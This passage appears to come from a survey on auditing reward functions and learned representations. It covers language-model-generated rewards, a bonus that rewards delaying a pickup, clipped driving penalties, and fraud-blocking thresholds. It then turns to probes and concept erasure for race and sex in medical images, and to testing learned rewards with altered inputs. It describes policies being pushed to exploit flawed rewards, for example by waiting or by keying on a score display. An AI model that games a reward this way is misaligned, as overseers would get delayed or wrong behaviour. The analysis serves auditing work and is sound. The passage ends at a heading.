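Waiting gives a higher return than picking up the pyramid immediately, and the same is true at the next step. If 70 steps remain, an agent that waits until the last one to pick up the pyramid gets a return of about 54.8. Even an agent that never picks it up gets 50.3, five times as much as one that picks it up immediately. One of the 174 inputs measures how much of the episode has passed, so the policy has the information it needs to wait until the end.

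In cases like this, waiting one step multiplies the value of the final reward by γ, so the agent loses (1 − γ) times that reward. Here the loss is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. Any bonus the agent can collect while waiting, minus the step penalty, must be smaller than this loss. The facing bonus is about ten times too large.

Jaswal and colleagues write that the added terms make the task easier to learn "while preserving the correct optimal policy". This is true only in the narrow sense that the best policy under the printed reward eventually picks up the pyramid, though as late as possible. The 99% success rate doesn't reflect this delay, because a pickup at step 80 counts as much as one at step 10. For the same reason, the search couldn't select against the bonus. The search may even have favoured the bonus, since an agent that stays in front of the pyramid has more chances to discover the pickup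 action.

Neither the printed code nor the paper's table of reward terms includes a limit on the bonus, but the printed code is abridged and the full version might have one. An auditor would need to check LIMEN's code, which Jaswal and colleagues have published. The rewards for the other two puzzles, as printed, include a similar bonus of 0.5 for being ready to put the object down in a valid place. By the rule above, the loss from waiting is at most 0.15 in the second puzzle and about 0.2 in the third, so delay is worthwhile in both.

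This doesn't prove that the trained agents wait, since training may have stopped before they discovered the advantage of waiting. A log of pickup times would show whether they do. A delay on a grid is harmless, but if a hospital's scheduling system received a bonus for every day a patient was ready to go home, the bonus would likewise reward delaying the discharge.

### Readable code and understood consequences

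Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue in *REvolve* that rewards written as Python code are interpretable, unlike reward models trained on human preferences, and therefore more suitable for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars. The comparison with reward models is fair, since anyone with the printed code can do the calculation for the pyramid on paper. But someone still has to do it, because a person can understand every line of the pyramid reward without noticing that it favours waiting.

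REvolve replaces the success measure with human judgments. In each round, ten volunteers each compared 20 pairs of short driving videos, and a chess rating system converted their choices into scores. GPT-4 then created new rewards by changing one term of a successful reward or combining terms from two. In the final comparison, the best policy had a rating of 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver and 1397 for a policy trained on a hand-designed reward.

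The top of the winning program sets a penalty of −100 for a collision and −10 for driving below 4.5 metres per second, but the last step of the calculation limits the total to the range from −1 to 1, so both penalties become −1. Someone who read only the top of the program would wrongly conclude that it penalises a crash ten times as heavily as driving slowly. If the car brakes for an obstacle and its speed drops below 4.5 metres per second, every slow step is penalised as heavily as a collision. The system still has a reason to avoid a crash, because a crash ends the episode and the car would lose its future rewards, but the −100 does not add to that reason.

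The same limit makes the terms for staying in the middle of the road and for smooth steering irrelevant when the car is in the target speed range, from 9 to 10.5 metres per second. In that range the speed term alone is between about 1.5 and 1.8, and the other two terms are never negative, so the limit always reduces the total to 1. A car that swerves at 9.75 metres per second gets the same reward as one that drives straight at that speed. The two terms affect the reward only when the car is outside the target range and above 4.5 metres per second.

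The policy's driving nevertheless impressed the volunteers, perhaps because a car that leaves its lane soon hits something. It did worse in a new setting with more traffic, where policies trained on this reward lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the hand-designed reward and 1,000 for a human driver. Hazra and colleagues suggest the policy's vision sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. The equal penalties for crashing and driving slowly may also have contributed. The team could test this by retraining without the limit.

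Names in the code can also be misleading. An example program in the Eureka paper has a term called an angular velocity penalty, which a reader would expect to discourage a robot hand from spinning an object too fast. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and jumps to 0.2 just above it. It then shrinks as the object spins faster, to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. A minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty fall where its name implies that it should rise. Someone who read only the names would miss this, though it is obvious after trying two or three speeds.

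### Generated rewards for blocking payments

The eBay system from 2025 used the same kind of loop for a decision that affects real customers. Its policy decides whether to block a payment at two checkpoints, before and after the card issuer's check. Three small language models wrote the rewards in about 60 rounds of ten programs each, with or without human-designed examples in the prompt.

Qu and colleagues print two programs written by the model Mixtral. The one written without examples gives a reward of 1.2 for blocking a fraud at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second. It subtracts 0.5 for missing a fraud and 0.1 for blocking a genuine payment. These values are per payment, because the program's weighting by dollars cancels out. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected reward at the second checkpoint is 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) for blocking and −0.5p for passing. Blocking therefore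 has the higher expected reward when p is above 1/15, or about 6.7%.

The same calculation for the other rewards gives very different results:

| Reward | Blocking is better above a fraud risk of | Precision when catching 80% of fraudulent money |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed, if α = 0.6 | 60% | 69.65% |
| Mixtral without examples | 6.7% | 72.71% |
| Mixtral with examples | 0.2% | 73.41% |

Under the last reward, the system should block a payment even if it has a 99% chance of being genuine. The policies still perform similarly because the team doesn't use their decisions directly. Each policy produces a probability of blocking, and the team chooses a cut-off at each checkpoint so that the system catches a set share of the fraudulent money. These cut-offs replace the thresholds implied by the rewards. The reward still affects how the policy ranks payments by risk, but an auditor would have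 to look at the cut-offs to find out how many genuine buyers the system blocks.

When the system had to catch 90% of fraudulent money, the generated rewards reached a precision of between 53.65% and 58%, so some of them did worse than the hand-designed reward, which reached 55.7%. The feedback in the prompts also included precision on test data. If the final comparison used the same data, the generated rewards had an advantage over the hand-designed one. A later test covered six months and 7,834 frauds, almost ten times as many as the first, and the generated rewards performed better than eBay's older model throughout. This is better evidence that they work, although it doesn't compare them with the hand-designed reward.

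Qu and colleagues acknowledge that rewards from language models have some "black-box" behaviour, especially when the prompt contains no examples. They try to reduce it by explaining the business terms and goals in the prompt, so some parts of the program can be traced back to it. For example, the first checkpoint has a higher multiplier because the prompt included the company's goal of blocking more fraud there. But the prompt gives no reason for the exact values, 1.2 and 0.9, which make catching a fraud early earn a third more than catching it late. The language model supplied those values, and the search accepted them.

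### Why a surviving term may have no reason behind it

A search scores whole programs, so the winning program keeps all its terms, including any that had no effect or did too little harm to prevent its selection. A term's presence in the final program is therefore weak evidence that it is useful.

REvolve's best reward for a robot hand that opens a door contains a harmful term. The term is described in the program as a penalty for the distance between palm and handle, but the penalty is highest, at 1, when the palm touches the handle, and falls to 0.95 at half a metre, so the hand has a small incentive to stay away. The term survived because the hand still learned to open the door, which earns a reward of 100. In the hand-designed reward that the paper prints for comparison, the distance term also has a sign that rewards being far away. This could be a misprint or a real error, and nobody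 who prepared the paper for publication seems to have noticed it.

Explanations of why a program improved can also be uncertain. In an early LIMEN reward for the four-legged robot, the terms for returning to the starting point counted only while the robot was upright. A later version dropped this condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the improvement to this change, but the later version also had new inputs, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

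REvolve asks GPT-4 to give a reason for each change. In one example, after people complained about rough steering, GPT-4 squared the measure of steering variation to penalize small corrections less and large swings more. A reader can confirm that the formula has that effect, but GPT-4 wrote the reason before the training run, so it is a prediction about what would help. A useful record would include both the reason and the training result.

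A developer can test a term by deleting it and training again. For LIMEN's four-legged robot, testing each of the 14 terms in turn would take less than three hours, since the search took 5.6 hours for 30 pairs of programs, or about 11 minutes per pair. However, three training runs are too few to detect a small effect, and terms can overlap in what they reward. Three of the 14 terms concern staying upright, so each might look useless while the other two remain. In medicine or lending, the test would also depend on how well a simulator or past data represent real patients and borrowers.

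Hand-designed rewards often have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal. For the hand-designed driving reward in the REvolve paper, experts chose the four terms, but the team picked the weights, such as 0.76 for smooth steering, only because they scored best among 17 combinations. Still, the experts had reasons for the terms, and there are only four, so a company that has to justify its model to a regulator could start by explaining them. With a generated reward, it might first have to find out what each term does.

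### Checking generated rewards before relying on them

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each generated reward as a hypothesis to test during training. The method copies a partly trained policy several times, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies by a common success measure. Because the copies all start from the same point, differences in earlier training can't explain the result. If the winning reward changes when the test is repeated, or wins only by a small margin, the method does not commit to it.

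Wu and colleagues' main finding is that the best reward depends on how capable the policy already is. On a difficult task with a simulated robot arm, comparisons early in training were unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent guidance. Later comparisons favoured a reward closer to the actual goal. When the policy trained on the second reward from the start, its success rate peaked at 21.5% and fell to 2.2% by the end. When it started with the first reward and then switched, its success rate peaked at 38.9% and ended at 16.3%. With one set of rewards from a language model, switching raised the peak from 21.1% to 63.9%, but with another set it raised the peak only from 14.5% to 20.7%. Each figure is an average of eight runs that varied widely. Wu and colleagues stress that no single schedule is best for all rewards.

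These results weaken a common assumption behind the search loop, that a reward's quality doesn't depend on when the system uses it. A program that loses an early comparison might have been the better choice later. Switching programs during training also complicates an audit, because the policy has no single reward function. To reconstruct what the policy was trained to do, an auditor needs both programs and the point at which the developers switched.

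RHyVE would not have caught the facing bonus, because it ranks rewards by the success of the policies they produce, and a late pickup still counts as a success. It could catch the bonus if its measure also counted the steps before the pickup. However, developers would think to measure a delay only if they already suspected one, which they might come to do by working through the reward on paper.

Human reviewers are another possible check, but in the Eureka and REvolve papers' experiments with people, participants judged behaviour from videos and did not look for faults in the code. Videos would reveal some faults, such as one that made an agent stand in front of a pyramid for 70 steps, but videos of empty roads would not reveal the equal penalties for crashing and driving slowly. To measure how much protection readable code offers, researchers could give reviewers generated programs with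 known faults and record how many they find and how long it takes.

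## What a learned representation contains and why it is hard to check

When a neural network turns an X-ray or a payment history into a list of numbers, the numbers have no names or formulas, unlike system inputs defined by a program that a language model writes. It takes experiments to find out whether the list contains a patient's race, or whether a decision depends on race.

### Single coordinates need not mean anything

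Suppose a bank scores an account's risk from two inputs, the number of late payments (a) and the customer's years with the bank (b), with weights of 3 and −1. A customer with two late payments and one year at the bank has inputs (2, 1) and a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. A second system uses the sum and difference of those inputs, (3, 1), with weights of 1 and 2, and its score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Both systems give every customer the same score, because (a + b) + 2(a − b) = 3a − b.

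The weights of the first system show that it counts long-standing customers as safer. In the second system, both weights are positive, and neither input is a quantity anyone would ask about. Lists of any length can be mixed this way without changing the scores, because later weights can undo any reversible mixing of the inputs. Ordinary training depends only on the scores, so it does not favour the version with meaningful coordinates. Potential shaping creates the same kind of problem for rewards, since many different formulas train the same behaviour.

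Some researchers hoped that a network could find the separate causes of variation in its data and give each one its own coordinate, producing a "disentangled" representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine such a representation. For example, if two independent factors both follow the standard bell curve, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve. Either pair could have generated the same data, so no algorithm can tell from the data which pair is real. The theorem also covers other distributions of independent factors, and there are always infinitely many such mixtures in which every new coordinate depends on every old one.

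A method whose built-in assumptions suit the data could still succeed. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. But an auditor who has labels, such as the patients' ages, can search for the combination of coordinates that tracks age.

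### More features than dimensions

A representation can also hold more features than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features f into a shorter list x and then try to recover the original:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose b is zero and three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent. If only the first is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct answer, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, their readings are 0.5 each instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only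 if the features rarely occur together.

The readings of −0.5 are interference, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes as the distortion that comes with a network's extra capacity. Interference makes an audit harder because the first coordinate changes with all three features instead of representing just one. A simple formula for reading one feature can also pick up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that for one linear formula to work for every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such features. *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is very unclear how far its results apply to real networks, so an auditor should treat superposition as a likely complication, not as a measured property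 of a given medical or banking model.

### Reading an attribute with a linear probe

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover an attribute from a representation. The auditor freezes the model, runs several thousand X-rays through it, and records the numbers x that it produces at a chosen layer. The auditor also needs the attribute itself, such as each patient's sex, from hospital records. A small classifier then learns one weight for each number from some of the patients:

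P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The auditor tests the classifier on the remaining patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the attribute than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) made the contents of learned representations a pressing issue in medicine. Its preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that networks trained to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. On X-rays from other hospitals, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98. Radiologists cannot identify race from these images. The team also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new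 final layer to predict race. The resulting AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

The team then searched for the cue and did not find it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and lists of the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Networks still reached 0.94 to 0.96 after the team clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. Blanking out any one ninth of the image made almost no difference. The team also used saliency maps, which show where a network's output is most sensitive, and the AUC stayed above 0.86 when they covered the regions the maps marked as important. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. An auditor can thus establish that a representation contains an attribute without learning where it comes from,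 and hospitals cannot remove the attribute just by cropping the images.

Other kinds of image may contain less information about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

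Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, can encode more demographic information than specialised networks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that a foundation model's representation differed more between the sexes and between racial groups than that of a network trained for one diagnostic data set. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a linear probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that the probe recovered more demographic information from the foundation model's representation than the radiologists could from the images.

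### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Banerjee and colleagues thought it likely that diagnostic networks use racial cues in their decisions, but their probe could not show this. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the disease score is their sum, and the patient's sex can be read from their difference. A probe would perfectly separate patients with (3, 1) from patients with (1, 3) by sex, but both have a disease score of 4. Sex has no influence on the decision, even though the decision and the probe use the same two numbers.

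Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that a probe's high AUC can reveal little about what a network learned in training. Their race probe reached an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80 on a disease-detection network and 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Much of the information the probe found was therefore already in the X-rays, and almost any transformation would have preserved it.

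A failed probe is more informative than a successful one, as long as the probe is at least as flexible as the layers after the representation. If the probe is less flexible, those layers could still use information it missed. But a more flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so its success reveals less about the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk in a language model. The real task was to tell nouns, verbs and other parts of speech apart. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe could only memorise. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

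| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem to do equally well on the real task, but the largest learned random tags almost as well as real ones. An auditor of a medical model could assign each patient a random label, train the probe to predict it, and test the probe on other images of the same patients. If the probe predicts these labels well, its success with race or sex may partly come from recognising individual patients.

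Using control tasks means assuming that the representation doesn't help a probe learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after a probe that looked highly selective by other tests scored 74% on a control task. Hewitt and Liang also note that words are easier to identify from some layers, which makes memorising their labels easier. Other detection methods also need a baseline. In tests of *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a toolkit of 13 methods for finding shortcuts in medical representations, three methods reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

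### Removing an attribute to see what changes

To test whether a decision uses an attribute, an auditor can remove the attribute and see what changes. In the simplest form of concept erasure, the auditor finds the direction d, of length 1, that separates the average woman from the average man in the representation, and subtracts each patient's component along it:

x̃ = x − (x·d)d

If sex can be read from the difference between two numbers in a representation, erasing that difference turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). A disease score that adds the two numbers stays at 4, but a score that weights them by 1 and 2 changes from 5 to 6 because it depends on the difference. Researchers usually retrain the diagnostic classifier on the erased representation and report how much its AUC falls.

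A more thorough method, LEACE, guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data LEACE was fitted on. The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. In Sharma (2026), *Shortcut or Overlap?*, linear probes could no longer recover age from the erased representations of eye photographs, but a small neural network still could. On one data set, the network's AUC was 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after. If the system that receives the erased representation is itself a neural network, passing a linear check offers little assurance that it can't recover the attribute.

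A fall in AUC after erasure also has two possible causes. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, is more common in older people, so a model may rate any old-looking eye as more likely to have it, which Sharma calls a shortcut. But glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age may also delete genuine signs of disease, which Sharma calls an overlap. To separate the two, the study pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither attribute helps to predict the diagnosis. It then repeats the erasure on these pairs and subtracts the fall in AUC caused by erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes. Any remaining fall suggests an overlap, because a shortcut should no longer help the model within the pairs.

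Sharma tested 12 combinations of model and disease, using eye photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12, by up to 0.09. Matching on age eliminated the drop or made it negligible in most of them. Matching on sex as well left no drop above 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect. (One eye data set had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex.) Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the results.

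The matched test can miss large overlaps, though. When Sharma planted an overlap in one set of eye data, the drop in performance after erasure rose from 0.022 to 0.081 for all patients, but the matched test registered only 0.004 because the classifier had rebuilt most of the erased signal from related directions. In chest X-rays, the test registered 0.010 for the same kind of planted overlap. The eye results are therefore good evidence that the models used age as a shortcut, but weak evidence that they used nothing else connected with ageing.

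Adapting a model can change what information its scores reflect. On the small eye data set, further training left the AUC for glaucoma at about 0.83, but among healthy eyes the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A hospital would have missed this increase if it had checked only the original model or only the new model's accuracy.

### Does removal make diagnoses fairer?

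In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models with different methods and settings. Models whose representations contained more demographic information also had larger gaps between groups in the rate of harmful errors, such as missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". This correlation doesn't prove that the information caused the gaps, since a training setting could affect both. But some methods that discourage models from using or encoding group membership closed a 20-point gap in the rate of missed enlarged hearts between the oldest and youngest adults, with little loss of accuracy.

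The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, fairness at the original hospital was negatively correlated with fairness elsewhere. On average, models chosen for encoding the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original one. Probes can therefore help a hospital choose between models, though they cannot show what information a model uses.

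A later study of frozen foundation models found much less benefit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. They measured how well a linear probe could read each of 24 characteristics, and how much the AUC for ten findings fell when they removed each one:

| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
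|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models depended most on characteristics that occur with the findings, as heart failure does with fluid in the lungs, rather than on those that were easiest to read. The AUC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups was still 0.071. Removing race reduced the gap only to 0.070, and removing two heart conditions related to race widened it to 0.079.

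Kim and colleagues compared AUCs when they tested removal, so their gaps could not show one way in which a model can be unfair. If a model adds the same amount to the disease score of every patient over 80, the order of patients within that group stays the same, and so does the group's AUC. But more of these patients cross the cut-off for a positive result, whether or not they are ill.

This may explain why Askari and Golnari (2026) obtained a different result in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They erased sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-ray models and measured how often the models labelled patients with disease as healthy at a fixed cut-off. The gaps in this rate between age groups shrank. But erasure did not improve privacy, as an attacker could tell just as easily as before whether a patient's record was in the training data. An auditor who wants to know whether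 erasure helps has to specify which harm it should reduce and measure that harm at the cut-off the hospital uses.

Removal is not always desirable either. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer, so a model should rely on it as far as the medical facts justify. In some cases, their fairer models also gave less reliable probabilities.

### Proxies in customer data and hand-picked variables

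Banks and card networks build similar representations from payments. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. It learns by predicting the next transaction, including its merchant, city and amount. Other applications can then use the lists of numbers it produces, called embeddings. According to *Open Banking Foundational Model* (2025), embeddings are appealing because they can replace the slow, expensive work of designing features by hand.

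Deleting ethnicity from a customer's record does not remove it from such an embedding. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of three shopping habits occurs in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, independently of the others within each group. If we know only that a customer has one of these habits, the probability that they belong to the first group is 70%. For a customer with all three, the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. When people in the same group tend to shop in the same places, a network that predicts the next purchase will do better if its representation captures that pattern. *Open Banking Foundational Model* mentions that a bank can question a customer's stated address if their recent purchases were somewhere else, so a payment history can reveal where people live even if the address is not an input. In the X-ray case, race was never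 an input.

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) considers a bank whose model flags transactions for investigation. Customers in different demographic groups also differ in behaviour that the bank treats as a legitimate sign of risk. Part of the difference in how often the model flags each group's transactions may come through that behaviour, and the paper proposes to separate this path from the others. To judge whether the behaviour justifies the extra investigations, the bank needs evidence about money laundering, which a probe cannot provide. Probes and erasure also need labels, so a bank that does not record ethnicity cannot run these tests for it without getting the information elsewhere.

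Defenders of learned representations can reply that hand-picked variables also carry proxies. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that machine learning models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and doctors have used measurements like these for generations. So a hospital could still have this problem if it replaced its neural network with a short list of familiar variables.

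A short list of named variables can still be easier to deal with than a learned representation. In *Reading Race*, body mass index and diagnoses were far weaker proxies for race than the images, although other variables could be stronger. A bank can also debate whether to keep a variable, drop it, retrain the model and report any loss in performance. The nearest equivalent for a learned representation is to erase an attribute from it, but a neural network may still be able to recover that attribute. The advantage of a list shrinks as it grows, because hundreds of hand-picked variables can encode group membership in combinations that nobody chose, and dropping any one of them may change very little.

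## Testing a reward function from the outside

An auditor who cannot read a reward function can still feed it cases and record the scores. If the reward is a neural network, the auditor can also ask for its gradients, which show how much a tiny change in each input would change the score. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools require access to the network's internal activity, so a company that wants to keep its model secret can more easily allow outside tests.

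### A reward that paid out when the goal disappeared

Michaud and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to learned rewards. To make learning easy, they trained the network to reproduce the true reward at each step of an expert's behaviour, without noisy human judgements. The first test used an 11-by-11 grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. The network receives images of the grid before and after each step.

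The team began with gradient saliency, which computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel. The derivatives were large for the later image and small for the earlier one. This was surprising because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, so the true rule uses the earlier image to locate the goal. The team guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which was to give a reward of 1 whenever the later image showed no goal. In ordinary episodes the goal disappears only when the agent covers it, so both rules give the same rewards.

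To check the guess, they made images by hand that never occur in the game. The network's output was close to 1 instead of 0 when there was no goal, and close to 0 instead of 1 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them. It gave images with many goals a negative reward. A test on ordinary episodes would have missed these errors, since the network's outputs there closely matched the true reward.

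The team then trained policies in a version of the grid with a goal in both corners. Policies trained on the faulty reward had almost the same returns as policies trained on the true one. When the agent covers one goal, the other is still visible and the network outputs a reward of about 0. Everywhere else both goals are visible and the reward is slightly negative, so reaching a goal is still the best the agent can do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals. The agent would learn to go to that object and would receive nothing under the true reward.

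### A reward that depended on the score display

For Atari video games, the team used occlusion, which blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the most important region was usually the ball. In the submarine game Seaquest, it was the score display. Seaquest updates the score at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward. A reward learned from hospital records could go wrong in the same way if the records contained a field that staff fill in only after a patient recovers.

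When the team hid the score, the Breakout reward gave the same outputs as before and the Seaquest reward became much noisier. They then trained policies on the true reward and on the learned one, which had seen the score in training, and measured the true return of each:

| Game | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
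| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

The learned rewards did clearly worse here than in the grids, earning 35% to 58% of the return from the true reward. The saliency maps did not predict where hiding the score would reduce returns most. The return from the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest, where the reward depended on the score, and by 37% in Breakout, where it did not. Returns from the true reward also fell, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, although hiding the score left that reward unchanged. Some of the losses must therefore have another cause, such as differences between training runs or policies that used the score themselves.

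Saliency treats every change in output as equally important, and Michaud and colleagues argue that this is why it cannot predict behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same. If the best treatment scores 1.00 and the second best 0.99, swapping the two scores changes each output by only 0.01 but changes which treatment the system recommends. Simplifying a reward by removing its shaping, as Jenner and Gleave propose, would eliminate some of the irrelevant changes.

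Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting what to test with altered inputs. The choice of map matters, since the team found that several popular alternatives, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly. They also warn that their methods can create a false sense of security, because finding no problems doesn't guarantee that the reward is sound.

### Simpler copies and pass-or-fail tests

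A surrogate model is a simple model that an auditor fits to the outputs of a complicated one. Michaud and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos that fits decision trees to a reward function. The method ranks the features by their importance across all states. It also ranks them for individual states using LIME, which fits a linear formula around a single case. If the two rankings agree, Russell and Santos consider the features trustworthy as an explanation.

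Michaud and colleagues object that the reward may contain faults that the surrogate does not reproduce. In their grid, for example, a decision tree fitted to ordinary episodes could learn the rule "reward 1 if the agent covers the goal". It would match the network on every step in its data but fail to reproduce the network's output for an empty grid. The surrogate's accuracy depends on the range of cases used to fit it, so an auditor should include cases that are rare or absent in the training data.

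In Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), a person uses explanations of individual cases as pass-or-fail tests. The method finds many rewards that fit the training data. It then explains the most probable one to the tester by showing its output for a chosen case and the weight of each feature. If the tester rejects the explanation, they compare it with one from another candidate reward and pick the better of the two. The method rules out rewards that conflict with the tester's answers and repeats the process until one passes every test.

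Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people with dogs but include no dogs alone. The intended rule is to stop for a person or a dog, but the car may have learned to stop only for a person with a dog. They expect the dog to get a low weight under the faulty rule, which would let a tester spot the problem without having to think of testing a lone dog.

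This doesn't always work. Suppose stopping earns 1 when the rule calls for it and 0 otherwise, and the scene contains a person and a dog. Deleting the dog lowers the reward for stopping from 1 to 0 under the faulty rule, but leaves it at 1 under the intended rule because the person is still there. A method that measures importance by deleting features would therefore give the dog more weight under the faulty rule, and a tester who expected the dog to matter could approve the wrong reward. Checking the reward for stopping in a scene with only a dog would distinguish the two rules, but the tester would have to think of that test.

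### Two courses of action from the same starting point

Hand-made images take time and may show impossible situations. Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate comparisons automatically. Each one consists of a short stretch of recorded behaviour and an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward for both. For example, a car that drives straight might receive 4 and one that swerves 2, which suggests that the reward discourages swerving. A weighted sum of six criteria measures the quality of a comparison:

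| Criterion | What raises the quality |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward |
| Proximity | Similar positions and actions in both stretches |
| Diversity | Differences from the comparisons already shown |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the alternative, since a trained policy is then more likely to behave that way |
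| Sparsity | Short stretches |

A Monte Carlo search tries every state in the recorded episode as a starting point and builds the alternative one action at a time. It runs ten trials before choosing each action. Each trial follows a promising sequence of actions, adds a new one, completes the stretch with random actions and measures the quality of the result. The search updates its estimates with these results, takes the action with the highest estimate and continues until the stretch ends. It then keeps the best comparison from all the starting points.

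The team tested the search on a simulated burning building, where an agent must rescue seven people and reduce the fire. They learned the reward from 1,000 demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The search reached an average quality of 1.44 and took about 15 seconds per comparison. A faster method that makes three deviations and then follows the policy reached 1.32 in about five seconds, and random alternatives reached 1.10.

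To test how much a human reader could learn from the comparisons, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network in the reader's place. It used 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the time spent using an item, and trained on 800 comparisons to predict the rewards for new ones. The network predicted best when trained on comparisons from the Monte Carlo search, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. Some of the error may come from the features, or from the learned reward itself, which often gave different values to apparently similar situations.

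Validity was the most useful criterion for the stand-in, while sparsity seemed to help little or not at all. People might benefit more from short stretches, because they can consider only a few differences at once. The experiment had no human participants and covered one reward function in one environment. The method has to return the environment to an earlier state, which in medicine would require a simulator of the patient.

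Potential shaping can also make these comparisons misleading. With the shaped reward from the corridor example, comparing walking from A to B with waiting at A would suggest that being at B is rewarded, and the stand-in would get credit for predicting the difference.

### Rewriting an answer twice

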